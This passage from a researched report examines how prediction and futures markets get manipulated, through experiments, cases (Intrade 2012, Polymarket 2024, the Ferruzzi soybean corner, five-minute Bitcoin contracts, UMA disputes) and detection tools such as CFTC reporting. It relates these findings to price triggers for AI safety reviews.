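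The trades opened a 10-point gap between the markets where they pushed prices up and those where they pushed prices down. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so 44% of it had closed by then. Some markets had settled in that time, which removes any distortion automatically. In those still open after 60 days, other traders had reversed 41% of the push.

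One of the hypothetical triggers in the first section forces a hearing if a contract stays above 35 cents for two weeks. On these averages, a single push from 32 to 37 cents would leave the price between 35 and 36 cents after two weeks, enough to force the hearing.

Some kinds of market recovered faster than others:

| Manifold markets | Share of the push reversed after a week |
|---|---|
| All 817 | 25% |
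| Below-median number of traders | 17% |
| Above-median number of traders | 33% |
| Top quarter by number of traders | 37% |
| Below-median total volume | 19% |
| Above-median total volume | 31% |
| Question not on Metaculus | 23% |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% |

Traders who can look up a forecast on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, have less reason to treat Manifold's price as evidence, so a push is less likely to change their minds. That explanation fits the model Rasooly and Rozzi used to predict the difference, but only about 9% of the questions were on Metaculus, and the gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.096). The experiment also didn't assign these characteristics at random, so questions that attract many traders may differ in other ways that make their prices recover faster.

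An obvious objection to the main result is that traders had little reason to correct the prices. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than the equivalent of $2 to move. Under Manifold's pricing formula, a trader who fully reversed a $2 push in a market with a fair price of 50 cents could expect to gain about 10 cents. Automated traders did much of the trading on Manifold and can pursue profits too small to interest a person, but evidently they didn't remove the distortion either.

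Rasooly and Rozzi partly addressed this objection with a follow-up that used real money. From December 2024 to February 2025, they pushed prices by four points in 110 Manifold markets whose currency could be converted into dollars. Each push cost $15.72 on average. The gap again shrank over the next six days but did not close. Among markets with trading in the previous 24 hours, the reversal was 43%, compared with 51% for similar markets in the main experiment, so switching to dollars made little difference by itself. However, the reward for correcting a price was still only about 60 cents.

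Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a price push of the same size would last longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to undo and other traders might take such an expensive trade as a sign of inside knowledge. They did not test this. Traders who corrected the price would also earn more in a larger market, and Manifold's busier markets recovered faster, which suggests the opposite. Rasooly and Rozzi have better support for their claim that a real manipulator could do better than they did, since they traded only once in each market and always pushed the price by the same amount.

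The difference between Iowa and Manifold is probably real, because Iowa had about a thousand active investors watching one election, while a typical Manifold question had a few dozen at most. But the Iowa experiment included only 11 trades, too few to detect a small lasting effect, because unrelated price drift would soon hide it. Rasooly and Rozzi used 817 markets, enough for the drift to largely average out, so they could measure the gap after a week to within about a point.

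The study excluded markets that would not settle by the end of 2025 because very long-run markets are less typical of other exchanges, though it acknowledged that such markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. This exclusion matters for AI because contracts on AI timelines often have several years to run.

### Why two laboratory experiments disagree

Random bets show how a market responds when someone with no stake in the result moves the price. A price trigger would attract traders who do have a stake. The best evidence about them comes from laboratory experiments, where researchers supply all the information and can calculate the fair price exactly.

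Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, used an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders learned one amount it would not pay, and the other half learned the other, so together they had enough information to identify the correct amount. In some sessions, a number of traders received a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push the price up. Prices in those sessions were as accurate as in sessions without the bonus. The other traders knew that the bonus rewarded higher prices and allowed for it.

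Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to give manipulators the best possible chance. Eight ordinary traders dealt in a contract that would pay either 100 units or nothing, and each had a private hint that was right two times out of three. A separate group of forecasters, who couldn't trade, watched the market and divided a sum of money between the two outcomes. They earned more if they put more on the right one. In 16 of the 20 three-minute rounds, a manipulator joined the market. This person knew the true outcome, held a third of all the money, and earned only a payment that grew with the amount forecasters put on the wrong outcome.

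The correlation between the average price and the fair price was 0.69 in a session without manipulators and 0.59 in another, where ordinary traders had extra money to match what a manipulator would bring. In the session with manipulators it fell to 0.02, so the price contained practically no information. Forecasters with no experience did worse than they would have by guessing, because they tended to put more money on the wrong outcome. The best forecasters ignored the prices of completed trades and looked at the balance between standing offers to buy and sell, which the manipulators had affected much less.

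The manipulators also made money on their trades in almost 70% of the rounds, although their pay did not depend on it. Ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their money when a manipulator was present. The manipulators knew the true outcome, so they could make profitable trades as well as misleading ones, contrary to the usual assumption that manipulation is discouraged because it costs the manipulator money. An AI lab that trades on its own unpublished test results would have the same advantage.

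Part of the disagreement between the two experiments comes from how much money the manipulators had. A manipulator with a third of the market's funds can keep trading long after an ordinary participant would have run out. Incentives probably matter at least as much. Hanson, Oprea and Porter's manipulators kept their trading profits and bore their trading losses, so every purchase at too high a price offset some of their bonus. Several of them also wanted the same high price, and each would have preferred the others to pay to raise it. Deck and colleagues used one manipulator at a time, who lost nothing by trading badly.

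The other traders also knew more in the first experiment. They knew that any manipulation would push the price up, whereas in the second they knew only that a manipulator might be present and could be trying to push the price either way. This fits Hanson and Oprea's theoretical result that traders cancel out the manipulation they expect, so only the unexpected part affects the price.

A third experiment, by Oprea and colleagues (2007), helps separate these explanations. Its manipulators earned a bonus if observers predicted a particular value, unrelated to the true one. They tried to move prices, but the observers' predictions were no less accurate. So wanting to mislead an audience wasn't enough in that setting. But these manipulators still bore their own losses, and others had the same incentive, which suggests that the money and the freedom from losses caused much of the damage in Deck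 and colleagues' experiment.

That experiment had only one session of each kind, with eight ordinary traders in each. It shows that a manipulator can make a price useless, but it provides little evidence of how often that would happen. Each round ended after three minutes and a new one began, so the experiment also couldn't show how long the effect would last beyond that.

An AI developer trying to avoid a suspension would fall somewhere between the two designs. It would bear its trading losses, but these could be tiny compared with the cost of stopping a training run, and it could easily have more money than everyone else in a small market. But everyone would know that it wanted a low price on an accident contract. If a rival wanted a high price, other traders would again have to guess whether the price was being pushed up or down.

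### Wall Street bets and the crash of 2004

Between 1880 and 1944, New Yorkers bet openly on elections, in amounts far larger than the Iowa Electronic Markets ever handled. Bettors wagered $158 million, in 2000 dollars, on the 1916 presidential race alone. Party officials placed large bets under their own names, and each side regularly accused the other of betting to move the odds. Rhode and Strumpf searched old newspapers for such accusations and followed the odds in the days around each one.

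In presidential races, accusations against the Democrats coincided with a rise of about 12 points in their candidate's price over two days, followed by a sharp fall the day after. For Republicans, the price moved only about 2 points, and the change was gone by the next day. In a sample that also included races for governor and mayor, the Democrat's price was still above its earlier range five days after an accusation. Nobody knows which accusations were true, and some of the price changes may have been responses to real news.

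The best-documented modern case happened on TradeSports, an exchange based in Dublin, during the 2004 presidential campaign. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. on October 15, a contract on Bush's re-election was trading at 54. By 2:33 it had fallen to 40, and it then recovered to 50 before dropping to 10 moments later. TradeSports confirmed that one investor's large trades had caused the fall. On September 13 the same contract had dropped 13 points in 14 minutes, which commentators also blamed on manipulation.

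Rhode and Strumpf had the price and size of every trade, but no record of who placed the orders. They had no matching contract on another exchange to use as a control, so they compared the price with its own earlier level. Within five minutes of the start of the October crash, the loss to someone who had bought just before it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. After the September drop, this took about 45 minutes from the end of the selling. Both falls were far larger than any other change over a similar period in the six weeks of data.

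The October sales required about $20,000. The seller would have lost roughly $2,000, a little over 10%, by buying the contracts back immediately, or the whole stake by holding them until Bush won. Either loss may have been worth it for the publicity, since *The Wall Street Journal* covered the episode and Rhode and Strumpf note that a full-page advertisement in the newspaper would have cost $200,000. A trigger that responded to the last traded price would also have gone off, however quickly the price recovered.

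Rhode and Strumpf observe that the effects of such attacks lasted for days in old New York, hours in Iowa and minutes on TradeSports, and suggest that markets may have become quicker to correct them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because their New York data contain at most one price a day from each newspaper and so could not show a distortion that lasted an hour. The TradeSports seller also moved the price so far and so suddenly that anyone could see it was odd, whereas the five-point changes that lasted on Manifold looked plausible.

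### A wall of orders in 2012

A patient trader did much better on Intrade, the successor to TradeSports, in 2012. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, obtained every trade in its market on that year's presidential election, with an anonymous number for each of 6,300 accounts. One trader bet only on Mitt Romney and against Barack Obama. This person made more than a third of all the bets on Romney, and lost the entire stake of $6,882,186 when Obama won. (PBS gave the loss as almost $4 million, a figure from an earlier draft that covered a shorter period.)

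Unlike the TradeSports seller, who had accepted whatever prices other people were offering, the Romney buyer mostly posted large standing offers and waited. Only 27% of the trader's volume came from accepting someone else's offer. Anyone who wanted to lower Romney's price first had to sell this trader everything the standing offers covered, and there were usually more offers behind those. Rothschild and Sethi call the result a firewall. At critical moments of the campaign, and for several hours on election day, Intrade's price hardly moved while the price on Betfair, a larger British exchange, changed sharply.

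Romney contracts consistently cost more on Intrade than on Betfair. The trader withdrew the offers on election night as the polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state to finish voting, and Intrade's price immediately moved to Betfair's level.

The price gap between Intrade and Betfair disappeared along with one trader's orders, which is much better evidence of a distortion than that trader's loss. Romney could have lost the election even if Intrade's price had been fair, but the gap should have remained if it had come from something Intrade's other traders knew. Betfair's price may also have been wrong, so the gap measures the distortion only roughly.

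The price could stay distorted for so long partly because nobody on the other side had as much to spend. The second-largest stake among the most active traders was $2.1 million, less than a third of the Romney buyer's. It belonged to someone who bet mostly on Obama and made $867,059. Betfair did not accept customers from the United States, which kept many of the most interested people from buying on one exchange and selling on the other. Most Intrade traders were also committed to one candidate. Rothschild and Sethi found that 87% never switched from favouring one candidate to favouring the other, and that traders willing to bet in either direction, depending on the price, accounted for just 15% of the volume.

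The trader's motive remains unknown. According to Business Insider, Rothschild and Sethi considered three possibilities: the trader thought Romney was underpriced, was hedging another investment, or wanted to distort the price. They lean towards the third, and suggest that the aim was to help Romney's fundraising, morale and turnout. They doubt that the trader was trying to profit from share prices, because the usual link between election odds and the stock market had apparently broken down that year. The timing of the withdrawal supports their view, since keeping up Romney's price could no longer encourage anyone to vote in a swing state after the last polls had closed.

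In a later version of the paper, Rothschild and Sethi call the attempt sustained and "modestly successful", but also find that the market forecast well. These findings are compatible because Obama remained the favourite on Intrade, so people who only wanted to know the likely winner weren't misled. But a price trigger depends on whether the price is above or below an exact level, so an error of a few points could start or prevent a review even if the favourite stayed the same.

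### The French trader in 2024

In October 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that $30 million in bets from an unknown source had moved Polymarket's price on Donald Trump. The buyer was a French trader who put more than $45 million on Trump through four accounts. Polymarket investigated and concluded that he was acting on his own view of the election. He told the *Journal* that he had no political aim and only wanted to make money.

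Trump's price on Polymarket was about 50 cents at the beginning of October and above 60 in the second half of the month. He also became the favourite on Kalshi, Betfair and PredictIt, though generally by less. The best-known statistical forecasts, which relied mainly on polls, ended at almost exactly 50%. Comparing Polymarket with other exchanges is less useful here than the same kind of comparison was in 2012, because traders elsewhere could see Polymarket's price and may have copied it. If they did, any distortion would have spread, and the exchanges would have agreed because of the copying. There was also no moment like the one in Colorado, when the big orders suddenly vanished and showed what the price would be without them.

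Trump won, and early reports put the trader's profit at a little under $50 million. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, later estimated it at about $85 million after linking more accounts to him. Many people took the result as proof that the market had been right and the suspicions of manipulation wrong.

Trump's win is very weak evidence about whether the price was distorted. Suppose that before the election someone thought the 60-cent price was equally likely to be fair or to be 10 cents too high because of the French trader's purchases. A Trump win was 1.2 times as likely if the fair price was 60 cents as if it was 50 cents, so the result should raise this person's confidence that the price was fair from 50% to only 55%. Determining which view was correct with reasonable confidence would take about 150 such contracts, all on unrelated events.

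The profit adds nothing to that calculation, since anyone who bought at 60 cents would have gained if Trump won and lost if he didn't, whether or not the price was fair. Similarly, if Romney had won, the Intrade trader would have made millions and might now be known as a brilliant forecaster, even though the orders would have held the price in place just as they did.

The French trader's reasoning is more informative than the result. He thought that ordinary polls missed some of Trump's supporters, so he paid for private polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. If this method was sound, he was much like the insider in Kyle's model and his purchases brought the price closer to what it should have been, but if he misread his polls and was simply lucky, they moved it further away.

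Other traders had no way to tell, because they couldn't see his polls and the bets appeared to come from four separate accounts, which made one man's opinion look like agreement among several rich traders. If there was a distortion, nobody can say how long it lasted, because the contract settled before the price could drift back.

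## How can a large position distort the price at which a contract settles?

If a manipulator pushes a contract's price to 50 cents when the event has a 30% chance of happening, a trader who sells at that price gains 20 cents on average. This holds even if the manipulator keeps buying until the last minute, because the contract pays out according to the event. That safeguard disappears if the manipulator can also influence how the contract settles, because the trader can then lose money despite being right about the event.

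Traders who know that someone might force a contract to pay out will include that possibility in the price, which makes it harder to infer the probability of the event. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and traders think there is a 50% chance that someone will make the contract pay out whatever happens. The expected payoff is 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0.30, or 65 cents. Although that is more than twice the probability of the event, traders don't correct the price because they can't expect to profit by selling at it.

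### How a corner works

Some futures contracts settle by delivery of the goods. The seller of a soybean contract, for example, must either deliver soybeans to a place named in the contract, such as Chicago, or buy the contract back before it expires. A trader corners the market by controlling so much of the supply at that place that sellers have to deal with the trader. They then have to pay a higher price, and this forced price rise is called a squeeze. Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, counts 124 corners and squeezes in the United States between 1867 and 1921, the year before Congress outlawed them.

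Suppose a trader has quietly bought futures on 20 million bushels at $7.00 a bushel. Chicago has 8 million bushels available at that price, and each further million costs 5 cents a bushel more than the last because it comes from farther away. As the contract nears expiry, the trader demands delivery of 12 million bushels, and the last of these cost the sellers $7.20 a bushel. Sellers who still owe the other 8 million bushels would have to pay at least that much to deliver them, so they will pay $7.20 to buy their contracts back. The trader makes $1.6 million on those 8 million bushels.

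The trader also owns 12 million bushels in a city with far too many soybeans. Selling them at $6.90 loses $1.2 million and leaves the scheme with a profit of $400,000. At $6.85, the scheme loses $200,000 overall. Commodity traders call this final sale "burying the corpse". According to Pirrong, BP misjudged how much extra supply would arrive when it cornered propane in 2004, and lost money.

The sellers would not have sold at $7.00 if they had expected the corner. Pirrong explains their mistake with a version of Kyle's model, in which other people's trading hides the manipulator's purchases. Heavy trading makes it harder to push a price by ordinary buying, but it makes a corner easier if the supply available for delivery is small, because the manipulator can build a huge position unnoticed.

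A corner also requires storable goods, since the sellers could otherwise obtain the same goods and deliver them again. Electricity has to be used as it is produced, so Pirrong concludes that a trader must control power stations as well as hold futures to manipulate its price. GPU-hours can't be stored either, which suggests that a data-centre owner would be better placed than a speculator to squeeze the market for them.

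### Ferruzzi's soybeans

The Italian conglomerate Ferruzzi built a large soybean position in Chicago in 1989, which Pirrong's *Detecting Manipulation in Futures Markets* reconstructs from prices and shipping records. It is a clearer case of a corner than the Hunt brothers' more famous silver purchases of 1979–80, which Pirrong doubts were simply a corner.

US rules limited how many soybean contracts a speculator could hold, but Ferruzzi, which processed and exported soybeans, had a hedger's exemption. At the beginning of May it held futures on about 20 million bushels for delivery that month. The CFTC and the Chicago Board of Trade, which listed the contracts, asked it to sell. Ferruzzi replied that it had legitimate uses for the soybeans. The exemption ended only on the last day of trading in the May contract, too late to make much difference. Sellers delivered about 9 million bushels in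 total, so Ferruzzi must have sold contracts for at least 11 million.

It then did the same in the July contract. By June 30 it held futures on more than 20 million bushels, about 35% of the open interest, and owned about 85% of the soybeans available for delivery. Its position was five times the deliverable supply, but the trades that built it made up less than 1% of the July contract's trading volume.

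After trading closed on July 11, the CFTC revoked the exemption again and the exchange ordered all large traders to sell off their positions over the remaining days. Ferruzzi went to court to stop the order and failed. The table compares the moves in the July price with those Pirrong would have expected from the prices of later contracts, soybean products and soybeans in central Illinois.

| Dates in 1989 | What happened | Unexplained change in the July price |
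|---|---|---|
| May 23–30 | Traders began to expect a squeeze | +3.2% |
| July 12 | Trading resumed after the order to sell | −1.8% |
| July 18–19 | Traders feared that Ferruzzi would defy the order | +3.2% |
| July 20 | Ferruzzi had sold almost everything | −6.4% |

Pirrong estimates that the squeeze raised the July price by at least 5%. The distortion lasted about eight weeks, and people in the business knew about it for most of that time. In the last week of May, almost all soybean processors stopped using the July price to set their own bids because they no longer thought it reflected supply and demand. Knowing about the distortion didn't let people in the business remove it, because trading against it meant selling July contracts and delivering soybeans, and it had become very expensive to bring more soybeans to Chicago.

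The exchange gave Ferruzzi the largest fine in its history, and the company paid $21.5 million to settle a lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing in either case. Farmers complained that the order to sell had lowered prices across the Midwest and favoured the people who owed soybeans. A drought in 1988 had left stocks low, which could explain high prices without any manipulation.

But a general shortage should have raised soybean prices everywhere, and it can't easily explain a collapse on the day Ferruzzi's position was gone. Ferruzzi's claim that it needed the soybeans is also hard to believe. On May 8, taking delivery in Chicago and shipping to the Gulf of Mexico cost 20.5 cents a bushel more than buying soybeans already at the Gulf, yet Ferruzzi shipped soybeans there from Chicago.

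### Moving a published price

Many futures contracts replace delivery with a cash payment based on a published market price. Nobody can demand goods under such a contract, so an ordinary corner is impossible. *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"* (Kumar and Seppi, 1992) showed that a trader who knows nothing about the goods can still profit from manipulation.

In their model, the manipulator first builds a futures position when nobody has private information about the later price. Market makers have little reason to fear a better-informed buyer, so these purchases barely move the futures price. Just before settlement, the manipulator buys in the spot market, where people trade the goods themselves for immediate delivery. By then, some spot traders have private information. Market makers can't tell the manipulator from these traders, so they raise the spot price, and the futures contracts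 pay more.

Kyle's price rule shows why this suits a large trader. If the trader holds futures on *F* units and buys *x* units in the spot market, the spot price rises by *λx*. The futures gain *λFx*, while the trader overpays by *λx*² for the spot purchase. The profit is

*λx*(*F* − *x*),

which is greatest when *x* is half of *F*. Suppose the trader holds futures on 100,000 barrels of oil, and buying 10,000 barrels raises the spot price by 10 cents. Buying 50,000 barrels raises it by 50 cents, which adds $50,000 to the value of the futures and costs $25,000 in overpayment. With twice the futures position, the best profit is four times as large.

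This arithmetic assumes that market makers don't expect the push. In Kumar and Seppi's full model, market makers know that someone may be manipulating, and the manipulator buys or sells at random to stay unpredictable. Manipulators' profits fall to zero as their number grows. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2019) adds that when hedgers also manipulate the settlement price, they can all end up worse off.

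Pirrong's survey gives two examples from energy markets. In 2006 the hedge fund Amaranth sold large amounts of natural gas futures in their last half-hour of trading, which lowered the price that determined the payout on its other contracts. The CFTC accused the trading firm Optiver of a similar scheme in oil and petrol futures. Optiver made only about $1–2 million, but its trades moved prices across the oil market, changing the value of other people's contracts by far more. On several days, prices stayed where Optiver had pushed them long after it stopped trading, presumably because other traders thought its orders reflected new information.

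Replacing delivery with cash settlement changes how traders can manipulate a contract but doesn't remove the opportunity. *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts* (Pirrong, 2001) proves that for any cash-settled contract, an exchange could design a delivery contract that a large buyer would find harder to corner. Sellers who can choose among several delivery points will use the cheapest, whereas a manipulator of a cash-settled contract can buy wherever the price is easiest to move. However, a large seller can manipulate such a delivery contract more easily.

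Some published prices don't come from trades. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of the interest rate at which big banks could borrow from one another. Each day a panel of banks submitted estimates, and the administrator discarded the highest and lowest and averaged the rest. Many of these banks held contracts whose payouts depended on the result. A change of 0.01 percentage points in LIBOR would change the payout on contracts covering $100 billion by $10 million a year.

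In Kumar and Seppi's model, a manipulator has to overpay to move the price, but a bank could try to move LIBOR just by submitting a different number. LIBOR's calculation excluded the highest and lowest submissions, which limited what one bank could do, but a small change was often enough and banks could also cooperate. Authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union obtained billions of dollars in settlements over false submissions to LIBOR and similar rates, including $2.5 billion from Deutsche Bank. Regulators then moved towards rates based on real transactions. Manipulating these rates costs more because it requires trading, but as Pirrong points out, people can manipulate transaction prices too.

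### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

Traders seem to have used Kumar and Seppi's scheme in prediction markets in 2026. On February 12, Polymarket launched a series of five-minute Bitcoin contracts. A new one opens every five minutes and pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of the period as at the beginning. Each contract settled on a single reading of a price that Chainlink, a data service, compiles from many exchanges. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied what happened on Binance, the largest of those exchanges, as each contract ended.

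In one model, a manipulator sometimes buys the contract and can then buy Bitcoin just before settlement. If Bitcoin has already risen, the manipulator does nothing, because the contract will probably pay anyway. If Bitcoin has fallen slightly, the manipulator buys some to bring the price back up. If the manipulator did this too often, market makers would learn to ignore late purchases and the tactic would stop working.

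The model also shows how manipulation harms people who hold the same side as the manipulator. Suppose someone buys an "up" contract, Bitcoin dips, and then an ordinary order to buy Bitcoin arrives. Without manipulators, market makers would treat the order as possible good news and raise the price back to where it started, so the contract would have an even chance of paying. Because the order might come from a manipulator, they raise the price less, and the contract is more likely to pay nothing. In a numerical example, ordinary buyers pay 50 cents for a contract that pays out only 47% of the time. The manipulator and the market maker on Polymarket share most of the difference, and the rest covers the cost of the manipulator's Bitcoin orders.

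Manipulation makes the price of Bitcoin less informative in this model, whereas Hanson and Oprea found the opposite. The difference arises largely because no extra informed traders arrive to profit from the manipulation. A manipulator who has bought the contract is also the only one trading in the last moments before settlement, so the price loses some information even if the manipulator does not push it.

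The main data cover 16,073 five-minute periods up to April 8. A typical contract had a volume of about 105,000 shares, each paying at most $1, while people traded $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance in the same five minutes. A manipulator could decide the outcome with less trading than that, because Bitcoin typically moved by less than 0.07% over the five minutes and a small push at the end could be enough.

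After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the period. The rise was about four times as large when the contract was still trading between 40 and 60 cents, where a push is most likely to change the outcome. In those cases about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, which suggests that much of the trading did not reflect information. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled in the same way, but the increase was only 7% and the price didn't reverse. A longer period gives Bitcoin more time to move well away from its starting price, so a push of the same size changes the outcome less often.

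Dai and colleagues then classified as manipulated the 10% of periods with the most unusual bursts of trading in the last ten seconds. When the burst in one of these periods went against a side that had been trading at 90 cents or more, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. Late orders could therefore overturn a nearly certain result, but honest trading on real news would move the price too. Hedging by Polymarket's market makers is a less convincing explanation, because a nearly certain contract leaves them with very little risk to hedge.

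To find out who profited, Dai and colleagues looked for accounts that had traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them overall. They found 821 such accounts out of about 243,000. These accounts gained $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods, and Polymarket's market makers lost $0.6 million.

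The study identified these accounts by their profits and didn't observe anyone's intent. The Binance data don't show who placed each order, so nobody has matched an account that won on Polymarket with a trader who pushed Bitcoin's price. Selecting accounts by their profits in certain periods would also include some that were merely lucky, and those would be expected to break even the rest of the time. Some of the $8.2 million may be luck. But the method would miss a manipulator who split the profits among many small accounts.

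A rule change provided stronger evidence. Bloomberg reported on the study in July, and on August 7 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price. From August 14 the average covered 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days from August 14.

| Five-minute Bitcoin contract | Before averaging | With a 60-second average |
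|---|---|---|
| Extra imbalance in Binance trading in the last ten seconds | 30% | 13% |
| How often a side priced at 90 cents or more lost after a large late burst against it | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| How often such a side lost in normal periods | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Gains in manipulated periods by 921 accounts identified before the change | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because accounts that had won by luck would also stop winning. The win rates don't have this problem, since they don't depend on which accounts made money. Publicity may have scared off some manipulators, but 323 of the 921 accounts kept trading, and there was little sign that anyone had started trying to move the price throughout the full minute. The most likely explanation is that people had been manipulating the settlement price and averaging made this unprofitable.

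### When token holders decide the outcome

Someone has to decide what happened before a contract on an AI accident or a peace agreement can settle, because there is no market price to look up. Polymarket leaves many of these decisions to a system called UMA, which Fortune (2024) described after that year's presidential election. A user proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, and others have two hours to challenge it by putting up their own. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital token vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. UMA penalises voters who end up in the minority. This encourages voters to be honest if they expect others to be, but it also encourages them to side with the largest holders.

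In March 2025 Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% on March 24 and 25, although there was no official agreement. Proposing the outcome had required a bond of only $750. After the proposal was challenged, the token holders who decide disputes ruled "yes", and anyone who had bet on "no" lost the whole stake.

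Many users blamed a single large holder, whom CoinDesk described as one of the five biggest stakers of the token. A security researcher estimated, in a widely repeated figure, that this holder cast about 25% of the votes from three accounts. That isn't a majority, so other holders must have voted the same way, perhaps because they agreed or because they expected "yes" to win. Polymarket said the market had settled too early and the ruling was unexpected, but it denied that this was a "market failure", refused refunds and promised clearer rules.

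In August 2025 UMA restricted who may propose an outcome, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, but token holders still decide disputes. In June 2026 they settled a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by the end of May. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reported that 98.6% of the voting power supported "no". Many traders objected, but Polymarket kept the result.

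Voters can also bet on the contracts they judge. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 disputes over four months and found that in 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the outcome, and the votes matched the bets every time. Someone who sincerely believes that the answer is "yes" may both bet and vote that way, so the match doesn't prove dishonesty. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation found a voter with a financial stake in only about one in five disputes, so the true frequency is uncertain. The *Journal* also found that in most disputes the ten largest accounts cast more than half of the votes, according to The Defiant (2026).

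A trader who holds enough tokens therefore only needs to buy the contract and win the vote, and doesn't have to keep the price distorted while others trade against it. Other traders may even help raise the price once they realise how the vote will go. Contracts on AI could be especially exposed, because people can reasonably disagree about whether an accident was "serious" or a company really "paused" its research, so a voter can plausibly defend a self-interested vote.

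## How is a distorted price detected?

Nobody can observe a contract's fair price, so an analyst who suspects a distortion has to look for indirect signs. The easiest first step is to check who holds the contracts. The analyst can then examine recent price movements and trading volume. Legal proof of manipulation usually takes years, if anyone obtains it at all.

### Who holds the contracts

A simple measure is the share of open interest that the largest traders hold. Every contract has a buyer and a seller, so analysts calculate this share separately for each side. The CFTC's weekly report on US futures gives the combined shares of the four and the eight largest traders on each side.

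A combined share of 40% could mean four traders with 10% each, or one with 37% and three with 1%. The Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of everyone's shares, separates these cases. Suppose six people hold all the "yes" contracts in a market. One has 40%, another has 20%, and the other four have 10% each. The index is

0.4² + 0.2² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.24.

Dividing 1 by the index gives 4.2, so this side of the market is about as concentrated as one with four equal holders.

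The calculation depends on correctly identifying who owns each account. If the largest holder splits the 40% equally among four accounts, an analyst who counts accounts finds nine holders, the largest with 20%, and an index of 0.12, half the true figure. The French trader who bet on Donald Trump in 2024 also used four accounts, and investigators later linked more to him.

A trader with large holdings may be able to move the price, but that doesn't mean the price is wrong. The holder may be a market maker, or a company hedging a real risk. Smart and colleagues' formula for a large trader's effect on the price is hard to apply here because it uses each trader's share of all the money available for trading, and open interest reveals only the money already committed. For a futures contract that settles by delivery, the holding also has to be compared with the deliverable supply. Ferruzzi's position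 in July soybeans was about 35% of the open interest but five times the deliverable supply.

Someone can also distort a price while holding very little. A trader who buys at noon to push a price over a trigger and sells at three o'clock will not appear in an end-of-day list of positions.

### What US exchanges must report

The CFTC can see much more than it publishes in its weekly report. Energy EXCH's *CFTC Approves Final Rules on Large Trader Reporting for Futures and Options* describes how brokers and clearing members send the agency the positions of the largest traders. The agency can then add up what one trader holds through several brokers.

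Most prediction-market contracts stayed outside that system because the CFTC regarded them as swaps. Congress had meant the swap rules for large private deals between financial firms, and they were a poor fit for small public bets, so from 2017 CFTC staff excused exchanges from them by letter. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Futures Reporting Regime for Event Contracts* counts 16 such letters, and Willkie's *CFTC Staff Issues Uniform No-Action Position on Swap Reporting for Event Contracts* (2026) explains that the latest one applies until exchanges must comply with a final rule.

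The CFTC approved that rule on November 23, 2026. It moves fully collateralised event contracts, whose traders put up in advance the most they could lose, to the reporting regime for futures. The change takes effect on January 29, 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). The parts most useful for detecting manipulation come later, under the phased deadlines described in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026).

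| What exchanges must provide | Starting |
|---|---|
| The time, size and price of every trade, published as soon as practicable | January 2027 |
| A report by noon on the next business day on how each contract settled and which data source decided it | January 2027 |
| Position reports | July 2027 |
| A daily file with each trader's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer, and anyone who guarantees the account or has at least a 10% financial interest in it | About the end of November 2027 |

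The position reports may cover most traders. FindKnowDo notes that the proposal had a default reporting level of 25 contracts, and 25 contracts that pay $1 each are worth at most $25.

The identity files should make it much easier to link accounts. If one investor finances six traders, the same name will appear six times. The employer field could reveal that somebody betting on a pause at an AI lab works there or at a rival. It would not have identified the fraternity brothers who bet on Jeff Bezos's Super Bowl plans, because they had heard about the plans socially.

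None of these files will show an outside stake. For example, exchanges don't collect information on whether a developer's business would lose money from a suspended training run. Financial stakes may also have become harder to see. In July 2026 the CFTC ended routine position reports for swaps on physical commodities, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update (July 17, 2026)* (2026). There will now be fewer records to help identify a trader who pushes a futures price to profit from a private swap.

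### What stays hidden on a blockchain

The rule covers CFTC-regulated exchanges, including Polymarket's US exchange but not its international one. The international exchange records its trades on a public blockchain, where outsiders can download every trade and the address of each wallet (a blockchain account) that took part. In that respect, they can see more there than on Kalshi.

Researchers can't see who owns the wallets. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines the exchange's records up to October 2025. At the time, the exchange did not check its users' identities, and anyone could open as many wallets as they liked. It formally barred people in the United States, but they could get around the ban by disguising their location.

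The blockchain also leaves out standing offers, because Polymarket matches orders off the blockchain and records only the resulting trades there. It would show a large block of offers like the one that held up Mitt Romney's price in 2012 only where somebody had traded against it. An analyst would have to save the order book while the offers were still open to see the rest.

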